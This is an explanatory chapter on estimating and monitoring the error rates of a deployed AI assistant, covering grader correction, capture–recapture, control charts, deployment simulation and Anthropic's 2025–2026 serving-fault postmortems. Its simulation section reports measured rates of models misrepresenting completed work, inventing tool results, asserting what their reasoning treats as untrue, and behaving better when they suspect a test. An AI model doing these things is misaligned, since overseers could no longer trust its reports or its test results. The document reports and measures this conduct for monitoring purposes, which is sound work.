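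Raw agreement with human labels can mean little. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report that on one set of chatbot replies, a rule that gave every reply the same rating matched the human label 60% of the time, while three language models used as graders matched it 39% to 55% of the time. Human raters sometimes disagree too. On six sets with rating scales and several raters, a single rater exactly matched the rounded average of the others between 51% and 73% of the time.

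A third reviewer can settle each disagreement by majority vote, and someone who knows the rules well can decide cases where the instructions are unclear. The error rate can depend heavily on how the shop settles disagreements. In the example, it is 3% if an answer counts as wrong only when both reviewers say so, and 10% if one verdict is enough. The shop should therefore keep the original verdicts and report how much the error rate depends on disputed cases. *Agent Skills in the Wild* similarly reports that 26.1% of the add-ons were vulnerable, or 29.9% if all those its classifier left uncertain were too.

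### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader can judge every answer, but the share it flags isn't the error rate. Let $f$ be the share flagged, $t$ the true error rate, $r$ the grader's recall and $s$ its specificity. The flagged answers consist of wrong answers that the grader catches and right answers that it flags by mistake:

$$f = r\,t + (1-s)(1-t)$$

Collecting the terms with $t$ gives $f = (r+s-1)\,t + (1-s)$, and so

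$$t = \frac{f+s-1}{r+s-1}$$

This formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for graders in the same way.

If the grader has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 and flags 5% of answers, the true rate is 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. Precision, $rt/f$, is about 42%. The next table varies the specificity and keeps the flagged share and recall fixed.

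| Specificity | Estimated error rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5.1% | 81% |
| 0.98 | 3.8% | 62% |
| 0.97 | 2.6% | 42% |
| 0.96 | 1.3% | 21% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% |

At a specificity of 0.95, mistaken flags on correct answers would account for the entire 5%. At 0.94 the formula gives a negative rate, so at least one of the inputs is wrong. Recall matters less. With specificity at 0.97, raising recall from 0.70 to 0.90 lowers the estimate only from 3.0% to 2.3%. Dobi and colleagues likewise warn that when violations are rare, false alarms distort the estimate more than missed violations do.

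#### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The shop has to estimate recall and specificity from answers that people have judged. Suppose reviewers judge a random 600 answers.

| | Flagged by the grader | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Right | 18 | 566 | 584 |

Recall is 81% and specificity 96.9%, so if the grader flags 5% of the full 50,000, the corrected rate is 2.5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of such an estimate. For an error rate, it is

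$$\text{Var}(t) \approx \frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-t)^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_{\text{right}}} + t^2\,\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_{\text{wrong}}}}{(r+s-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers graded, and $m_{\text{right}}$ and $m_{\text{wrong}}$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the human-labelled set. The 95% margin is about 1.9 points either way. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the specificity term, so grading more answers would barely help, while having people label more right answers would.

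The shop would do better here to ignore the grader. The reviewers found 16 errors in 600 answers, or 2.7%, with a margin of only 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected grader beats human review alone, assuming that people label the same number of answers either way and the grader judges an unlimited number. If recall and specificity are both 97%, the grader helps only when the error rate is between about 3.4% and 96.6%. If both are 99%, it starts to help at an error rate of about 1%. None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough to beat human review on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test.

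*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar comments. GPT-5.4 judged 65,704 pairs of comments, and people labelled 164. Measured against those labels, GPT-5.4's recall was 87% (61 of 70) and its specificity was 97% (91 of 94). The researchers calculated a confidence interval with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation many times on randomly redrawn data. They redrew the papers 10,000 times, and each time also drew a new recall and specificity, because so few labels leave both uncertain. For example, three mistakes in 94 pairs are compatible with a specificity anywhere from about 91% to 99%.

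### Validating the grader on production answers

A shop that measures specificity on tidy test questions may get 0.99 when specificity on answers to real customers is 0.97. If 5% of answers are flagged, it would report an error rate of 5.1% instead of 2.6%. The human-labelled answers should therefore be a random sample of production outputs.

Before launch, a grader at Pinterest must agree closely enough with the majority of three human labels. After launch, people keep checking a random part of the daily sample, drawn with the same probabilities as the rest. A grader may make more mistakes on refunds than on opening hours, so if the shop samples risky topics more heavily, it should weight the labelled answers in the same way. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate, and Dobi and colleagues suggest correcting it once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

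The grader's recall and specificity can also change with the model that writes the answers. Suppose the shop's new model has a true error rate of 2.0%, compared with 2.6% for the old model. The new model writes longer answers, which lower the grader's specificity from 0.97 to 0.95, and the grader flags 6.5% of them. If the shop corrects this figure using the old specificity, it estimates an error rate of 4.5% and wrongly concludes that the new model is worse.

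Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data when comparing two small models on biology questions. After both models' results were corrected with recall and specificity measured on only one of them, the comparison confidently favoured the less accurate model. A small denominator in the correction, $r+s-1$, is a useful warning sign. The denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags at random. For one grader, it was 0.38 on one model's answers to the biology questions and 0.09 on the other's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the measured specificity by about eleven.

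Fiedler recommends checking this figure separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives similar advice for a different reason. Using one model's answers to mark other models overstated the accuracy of those weaker than the marking model, especially those from the same company, because the marking model shared some of their wrong answers.

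### Combining a few human labels with many grader labels

Prediction-powered inference starts from the reviewers' verdicts on a small sample and uses the grader's verdicts on all the answers to reduce chance variation. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the basic method for a case like the shop's, with a few expert labels and many automatic ones. A common version is

$$t = h + \lambda\,(g_{\text{all}} - g_{\text{sample}})$$

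Here $h$ is the share of the sample that people judged wrong, $g_{\text{all}}$ is the share of all answers that the grader flags, and $g_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of the sample that it flags. If the sample is random, the last two differ only by chance. In the shop's sample, the grader flagged 31 of 600 answers, or 5.17%, compared with 5.0% of all answers. The sample seems to contain slightly too many suspicious answers, so the formula gives an estimate slightly below $h$.

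The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the grader's verdicts get. At 0 the shop uses only the human labels, and at 1 it uses the original method, which adds the average difference between the human and grader verdicts to the grader's overall rate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the grader is biased, and that a well-chosen $\lambda$ makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. With so many graded answers, the best $\lambda$ is the covariance of the human and grader verdicts divided by the variance of the grader's verdicts, which is about 0.41 in the example.

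| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged by the grader, uncorrected | 5.0% | 0.2 points, around the wrong value |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.5% | 1.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 2.7% | 1.3 points |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.5% | 1.5 points |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 0.41$ | 2.6% | 1.1 points |

With $\lambda$ at 1, the grader's mistakes add more noise to the estimate than its verdicts remove. With $\lambda$ tuned, 600 human labels give about the precision of 890. A grader that agreed more closely with the reviewers would save more labels.

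This method needs fresh labels for each period and each model. Suppose the error rate rises to 10% while the grader's recall stays at 0.80 and its specificity at 0.97. The grader would flag 10.7% of answers. With $\lambda$ at 1 and last month's labels, the shop would subtract the old difference of 2.5 points and report 8.2%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 10%, because it relies only on recall and specificity, which have not changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. In Fiedler's simulations, however, the tuned prediction-powered method performed better when graders were weak, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference between two models about as often as they should. A shop that can label a new random sample each month should probably use the tuned method, and one that has to reuse old labels should use Rogan–Gladen and check whether recall and specificity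 have changed.

### Errors too rare to appear in a sample

Reviewers may read thousands of answers without finding a leaked address. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ random answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit on $p$ of roughly $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Finding none in 3,000 answers still allows a rate of about 0.1%, so a service that gives a million answers a day could be leaking about 1,000 addresses a day.

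That service would have to review 300,000 answers and find no leaks to lower the limit to ten a day by random sampling alone. The limit holds only if reviewers recognise every leak. If they catch only 80%, the limit after 3,000 reviews with no leaks found is 0.125%. The answers must also be independent. Errors tend to cluster within conversations, so 3,000 answers from 300 long conversations give weaker evidence.

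Filtering answers with software can make the search more efficient. Suppose a filter picks out the 1% of answers that contain an address, and reviewers find no leaks in 3,000 of those. Then at most about 0.1% of the filtered answers are leaks, or about ten a day if the model gives a million answers a day. This limit doesn't cover leaks that the filter misses.

### Planting known errors

The shop can test its checks by planting errors. It copies 100 correct answers from the log, puts a known mistake in each copy, and mixes the copies into the queue that the grader and reviewers see. The mistakes might include the 60-day rule, a wrong material or another customer's address. No customer receives these copies, and the shop leaves them out of its error rate.

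If the checks catch 80 of the 100 planted errors, their estimated recall is 80%. If they also found 160 real errors, the total is about 160 / 0.80, or 200, so they missed about 40. Because the test used only 100 planted errors, recall could be from about 71% to 87%, which puts the total between roughly 183 and 226.

The larger uncertainty is whether the planted errors resemble real ones. People tend to plant mistakes they can easily imagine, which may be easier to catch, and they can't plant mistakes nobody has thought of. If recall on real errors were only 50%, the 160 found would imply a total of 320. The shop can copy errors that customers have discovered and report recall separately for each kind of error. It should also avoid using a language model to write all the planted errors if a similar model grades them, because the first model may produce only mistakes that the second can recognise.

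### Estimating what two checks both missed

Biologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same method, capture–recapture, to estimate how many defects remain after two people inspect a program. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) sets out the calculation.

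Suppose two checks examine the same outputs. One finds 120 errors and the other 50, with 30 in common.

| | Found by the second check | Missed by the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the first check | 30 | 90 |
| Missed by the first check | 20 | Unknown |

The first check found 30 of the second check's 50 errors, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all errors, its 120 finds imply a total of 200. The two checks found 140 different errors, so the estimate is that 60 went unnoticed by both. The general formula is

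$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers found by each check and $m$ is the number found by both. With small counts this can be biased, and Chapman's version reduces the bias:

$$N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

It gives an estimate of 198 errors here. The interval formula in *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which applies the method to cases of the disease in two reporting systems, gives a range of about 161 to 235. Between 21 and 95 errors would then have gone undetected by both checks.

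The counts must include only confirmed errors, because false flags make the estimate too large. If the first check added 30 false flags and the second added 10, with none in common, the estimate would rise from 200 to 150 × 60 / 30 = 300. The same problem occurs in ecology when a faulty genetic test makes one animal look like two, and the nonexistent animal never turns up again. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that such "ghost" individuals make the estimated population too large. The two checks also have to identify errors in the same way, so that the shop can tell when both have found the same one.

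### When the checks share blind spots

The calculation assumes that finding an error with one check doesn't make the other more or less likely to find it. Suppose there are really 400 errors. In 200 of them the assistant invented a detail, and the checks find these independently, 60% by the first and 25% by the second. The other 200 come from outdated help pages, and both checks miss all of them because they compare the answer with the same outdated page. The counts are still 120, 50 and 30, so the estimate is still 200, and there is no way to tell from the counts that this is half the true number.

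The estimate can also be far too low when neither check completely misses any kind of error, but some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose 100 errors are easy and 100 are hard, and each check independently finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 100 errors, and 82 appear on both lists, so together they find 118. The formula gives a total of 122, which suggests that only four errors escaped both checks, when in fact 82 did. El-Emam and Laitenberger discuss models that allow for differences in difficulty, but still found Chapman's formula the best choice for deciding whether to inspect a program again. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, however, concludes that no model is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates are substantially too low.

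Different language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Rao and Callison-Burch compared ordinary language-model graders with Jev, a differently designed model that outputs only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. When Jev was confident and wrong, the other graders gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap between two models' repeated errors, but the models they tested wrote free-form answers, which can be wrong in many more ways than a verdict or a multiple-choice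 answer.

*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier work showing that independence between lists can't be tested directly with only two lists, so more data of the same kind won't reveal dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, which make it possible to estimate dependence between pairs. Even so, three checks can still all miss the same errors.

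Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows how much the third source matters. The study estimated how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from incomplete logs, using two activity logs and, as the third source, a record of what had changed by the end. It set aside 23 test runs with integrity problems. In the remaining 277, the 95% interval contained the true number 269 times with all three sources, but only 10 times with the two activity logs alone. In a separate simulation, when the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the third source couldn't see, the share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, though the intervals were barely wider.

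The furniture shop should therefore choose checks that depend on different evidence. For example, it could use a grader that reads the help pages alongside a list of returns that the warehouse refused. These checks are less likely to miss the same errors than two graders that read the same page. If the shop has only two similar graders, it should treat the estimate as a likely minimum.

A random human review can also reveal errors that all the graders miss. If the 400 errors in the example occurred among 50,000 answers, the true rate is 0.8%, and a random sample of 3,000 should contain about 24 errors. The estimated total would then be roughly 240 to 560, above the 200 from capture–recapture. The reviewers need the current return rules, because with the old help page they would miss the same errors as the graders.

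## Noticing when the error rate changes

The furniture shop can also tell when its assistant gets worse if it repeats its random review every day. If the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, an assistant that gives 50,000 answers a day will get 500 more of them wrong. The shop can't fix this until it knows the cause, which the error rate alone doesn't reveal.

### Separating the causes

The error rate may rise because of a new model or prompt, outdated help pages, different customers or a changed grader. A fault in the hardware or software that runs the model (a serving fault) can also make answers worse, even when the model hasn't changed.

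| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| New model or prompt | Old and new versions, each answering randomly chosen customers on the same days |
| Serving fault | The same questions, model version, prompt and help pages on different days or different servers |
| Stale documents | The same questions answered from the live help pages and from pages that staff have just checked |
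| Different users | Error rates within each topic, before and after the rise |
| Changed grader | Verdicts of the old and new grader on the same stored answers |

The overall error rate can rise because customers ask different questions, even if the assistant hasn't become worse at answering them. In the earlier sample, 8% of refund answers and 1% of other answers were wrong. If those rates stay the same but refund questions grow from 10% to 25% of the total after Christmas, the overall rate rises from 1.7% to about 2.8%.

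Several of these comparisons need a fixed question set, such as 200 questions with known answers that the shop runs every morning. The questions should pass through the same app, servers and filters as customers' questions. Because the set never changes, a drop in the score can't come from a change in what customers ask. The shop can run the set once with the live help pages and once with a checked copy. If the score drops only in the live run, the pages are probably at fault. If it drops in both, the cause is more likely the model, the prompt or a serving fault.

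Whoever changes a rule should update the answer key on the same day. When the shop cut its return period to 30 days, an old key would have kept marking "60 days" as correct. A set of 200 questions is too small to show a slight rise in the error rate, since going from 2% to 3% would add only two wrong answers.

A staged release gives the new version to a small random share of customers while the rest keep the old one. Both versions then run in the same season, with the same help pages and grader, so these can't explain a difference between them. The shop should assign whole customers rather than single messages, or one conversation could mix the two versions. It should also compare reviewed errors rather than user ratings, which made the sycophantic GPT-4o update look good.

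Small differences take a long time to confirm. Reviewers have to read about 3,800 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3% with a 5% significance test. At 500 reviews a day, split equally between the versions, that takes about 15 days. Detecting a jump from 2% to 10% takes only about 130 answers from each version, so a team using a staged release can stop a badly broken version on its first day.

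### How soon a daily sample shows a rise

A control chart plots the share of wrong answers in each day's sample, with limits that chance alone should rarely cross. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, a guide to statistics software, describes limits set at a chosen multiple of the standard error above and below the average. With 500 reviewed answers a day, an average of 2% and a multiple of three, the upper limit is

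$$0.02 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{500}} \approx 0.0388$$

The chart's limit is 19.4 errors, so it raises an alarm when reviewers find at least 20 in one day. If the true error rate stays at 2%, that happens on 0.31% of days, or about once in 320 days. If the rate rises to 3%, reviewers find 15 errors on an average day and at least 20 on 12% of days. The chart then takes an average of about eight days to raise an alarm, and about one time in 20 it takes more than 23 days. The average number of days until an alarm is called the average run length. When the error rate hasn't changed, it equals one divided by the daily chance of a false alarm, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains.

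The calculation assumes the true rate is the same every day when nothing is wrong. Minitab's *Overview for P Chart* warns that extra variation can put more points outside the limits. If the shop's true rate were 1.5% on half its days and 2.5% on the other half, there would be a false alarm about once every 70 days. The shop can reduce false alarms by comparing Mondays with Mondays or charting each topic separately.

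A day with unusually few errors is also worth investigating. If the true error rate is 2%, the chance of finding no errors in 500 answers is about 1 in 24,000, so a broken review process is a more likely explanation.

#### Adding up small excesses

The control chart judges each day separately, so it ignores a run of slightly bad days. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, uses every sample up to the current one, as SAS explains. If $x_t$ is the number of errors on day $t$, one version suited to this example is

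$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 12)$$

The sum starts at 0, and the CUSUM raises an alarm when it reaches 12. The number subtracted each day is also 12, which lies between the 10 errors expected at a 2% rate and the 15 expected at 3%. The sum therefore tends to fall back to 0 when the error rate is normal and to grow after the rate rises. If reviewers find 14, 17, 11 and 18 errors on four successive days, the sum goes to 2, 7, 6 and 12. The CUSUM raises an alarm on the fourth day, although none of the four daily counts would have set off the control chart.

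| | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 320 days | about 370 days |
| Average time to detect a rise to 3% | 8.2 days | about 4.6 days |
| Extra wrong answers by then | 4,100 | about 2,300 |
| Chance of an alarm on the first day of a jump to 6% | 98% | 89% |

At roughly the same false-alarm rate, the CUSUM takes little more than half as long as the control chart to detect the small rise. The control chart is slightly quicker to detect a sudden jump. A shop can run both, but will get more false alarms than with either alone.

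Charting a grader's flags can reveal a change even faster. With a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, a grader that reads all 50,000 answers would flag 4.5% of them at an error rate of 2% and 5.3% at 3%. Chance variation is small in a sample that large, so the chart's limit would be about 4.8%, and a rise to 3% would almost certainly trigger an alarm on the first day. But the chart would also react to anything else that affects the flags, such as longer answers that the grader misjudges. The human review can show whether errors have increased.

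### Checking as often as you like

After a release, engineers want to look at the results every day. An ordinary significance test doesn't account for these repeated checks. If they test all the data collected so far at the 5% level after each of 20 equally busy days, they have about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm.

A sequential test keeps the total chance of a false alarm within a limit, however often someone checks the results. One kind uses a running score to measure the evidence that the error rate is 3% rather than 2%. The score starts at 1. Each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.03/0.02, or 1.5, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If the true rate is 2%, the average value of the score stays at 1 after every answer, so the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The shop can therefore stop the test and raise an alarm as soon as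 the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance that the alarm is false when the rate is still 2%.

If the true rate is 3% from the start, the score takes roughly 1,400 to 1,500 reviewed answers, or about three days of reviews, to reach 20. The test takes longer to detect a rise that comes later. After 30 days at 2%, the score would typically be below one trillionth and would need about a month at 3% to reach 20. The test therefore suits a comparison with a definite start, such as a release.

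The CUSUM avoids this problem because it never falls below its starting point. With 12.3 in place of 12, it is the logarithm of the same score, on a different scale, with the score restarted whenever it drops below 1. However, the CUSUM has no lifetime limit on false alarms, and it will raise one if it runs long enough.

### Simulating a release with past conversations

Instead of waiting for customers to meet a new model's mistakes, a developer can try the model on old conversations. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

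1. Pick past user messages at random, and keep each conversation up to that message. The old model's reply and everything after it are removed.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each known kind, and use the share of replies that it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the rates.

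The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details, left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content and false claims about completed work.

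#### How good the forecasts were

Across the GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. When the true rate had changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

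The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses. The researchers revised these forecasts after the model's release, but finalized them before looking at the production results.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
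| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the predicted rate.

Assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one takes much less computation than running the simulation. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than this assumption for only 11 of the 20 behaviours, and no more accurate on the researchers' planned overall measure. Many rates had barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. Where rates had changed by at least half, the simulation was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. It is therefore more useful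 for spotting large changes than for estimating a stable rate.

Williams and colleagues also separated two sources of error. They measured the effect of an unrealistic simulation by having GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations again and comparing the result with its real rates. They measured the effect of different conversations by having it also answer GPT-5.2's conversations in the same simulated setting. The largest errors came mostly from the unrealistic simulation, without which the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

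Rates also varied from week to week under the same model, often by more than they changed between successive models. Updates to the standing instructions may explain part of this variation. A deployer that compares only the last week of an old model with the first week of a new one could easily mistake ordinary variation for a difference between the models.

#### The forecasts for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used this method for its forecast, mentioned earlier, that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. It compared the two models' simulated rates so that flaws shared by both simulations would tend to cancel out.

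The simulation also predicted 10% fewer replies that conceal uncertainty and no calculator hacking. It predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and harmful replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It didn't adjust for testing many behaviours, so in 20 such tests, about two would look significant by chance alone.

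When GPT-5.5 answered its own past conversations, the simulated rates were off by a median factor of 1.5 for misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT traffic and 1.2 for forbidden content. These figures measure only how realistic the simulation is, not the error of the Sol forecasts. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real rates because it had since changed the simulation too much.

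OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. These forecasts don't cover most of the errors that worry the furniture shop, because the graders looked for misbehaviour, not honest mistakes about a return period. The shop could check for such mistakes by replaying old questions to a new model, using the help pages and rules from one chosen date.

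Outsiders can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The method's average error there was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 on OpenAI's recent conversations.

#### Why tool use is harder to simulate

When a model uses tools, its reply depends on things outside the chat. If the shop replays the chair conversation in December, the order lookup may show that the customer has already returned the chair. If the new model prints a return label during the test, a real customer may receive it. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls, and each may change the result of the next.

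OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools. It tested this on about 120,000 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. At first, the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. This raised the judge's error rate to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

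In the simulation for GPT-6 Astra, whose replies fooled the judge 42.6% of the time, OpenAI gave Astra and Sol the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a difference too large to be chance. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and it may have behaved better for that reason. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Test awareness is therefore less likely to explain the difference, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

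### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives an unusually detailed account of three serving faults that made some answers from its Claude models worse in August and September 2025.

The first began on 5 August, when the system started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

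About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server during the incident. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got many bad answers while others got none. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services were much less affected, with at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

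The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on one type of chip. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

Anthropic exposed the third fault while repairing an earlier problem. Different parts of the system calculated token probabilities at different levels of precision, so they could disagree about which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. Under certain conditions, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The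 same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4.

#### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent. Because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different systems, the reports were inconsistent and didn't point to a single cause. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a routine change made that day.

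Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. It had tried changes on small groups first, but the faults still spread.

A fault this small is hard to see in an overall error rate. If misrouting 0.8% of requests had made half of those answers wrong, a 2% error rate would have risen to 2.4%. With 500 reviews a day, the control chart described above would take about 50 days on average to detect that increase. Comparing error rates by type of server would be much more sensitive, but it requires a log of which server produced each answer. For the second fault, a daily count of English answers that contain Thai or Chinese characters would have been a more direct test, and Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters.

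Privacy rules also slowed the work. Anthropic limits when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These limits protected users' privacy, but engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce a fault.

Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished rolling out the fix to its own services and Google's on 16 September. It reversed the change behind the third fault for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It never reproduced that fault in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. It also promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, and to build tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy.

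The same company responded quickly to a more obvious failure. At 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026, around 10% of requests to many Claude models began to fail with errors. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) shows that the company announced an investigation at 17:29.

### Three product changes in 2026

Users of Claude Code complained again in March and April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), some cancelled their subscriptions, and some felt that Anthropic had dismissed their complaints. On 23 April the company published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

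| Change | Began | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten long waits | 4 March | 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| A fault in clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | Code quality fell |

The first was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but users preferred the better results.

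The second change was meant to remove old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A fault made it remove reasoning at every later turn too, so Claude continued without the reasoning behind its earlier steps. Code reviews and automated tests missed the fault. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause. A fixed set of single questions would have missed it too, because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle.

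Anthropic tested the third change for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, it removed instructions one line at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

None of the three changes affected developers who used Anthropic's API directly. A daily test through the API would therefore have missed the problems, while one that ran long coding sessions in the public version of Claude Code would have been more likely to detect them. Anthropic has promised to have more of its staff use the public version, to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to gradually release any change that might reduce quality. It says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the repairs possible.

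## Correcting an error that has already reached people

Repairing an assistant doesn't help customers who already have a wrong answer. Some will act on it weeks later, as the buyer of the chair did, so the deployer also has to find out who received it and tell them it was wrong.

### How far an error spreads

Suppose a large furniture chain has the same problem as the shop. From 1 September a 30-day limit applies to all returns, but the chain's assistant still tells some customers that they have 60 days. Let $N$ be the number of outputs a day and $p$ the share that carry the error. If it takes $d$ days to detect the error and another $r$ days to stop it, the number of outputs that carry it is

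$$E = N\,p\,(d + r)$$

If the chain's model produces 200,000 outputs a day, an error affects 0.5% of them, and the chain takes 14 days to detect the error and 2 more to repair it, 16,000 outputs will be wrong. Detecting the error in 7 days would cut that to 9,000. If the chain also blocked questions about returns as soon as it detected the error, it would avoid the 2,000 wrong answers given during the repair.

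The count of wrong answers starts on the day the answer became wrong, here 1 September, and its accuracy depends on the estimated error rate. If reviewers estimate from a sample that the rate is between 0.3% and 0.8%, the count for the 16 days is between 9,600 and 25,600.

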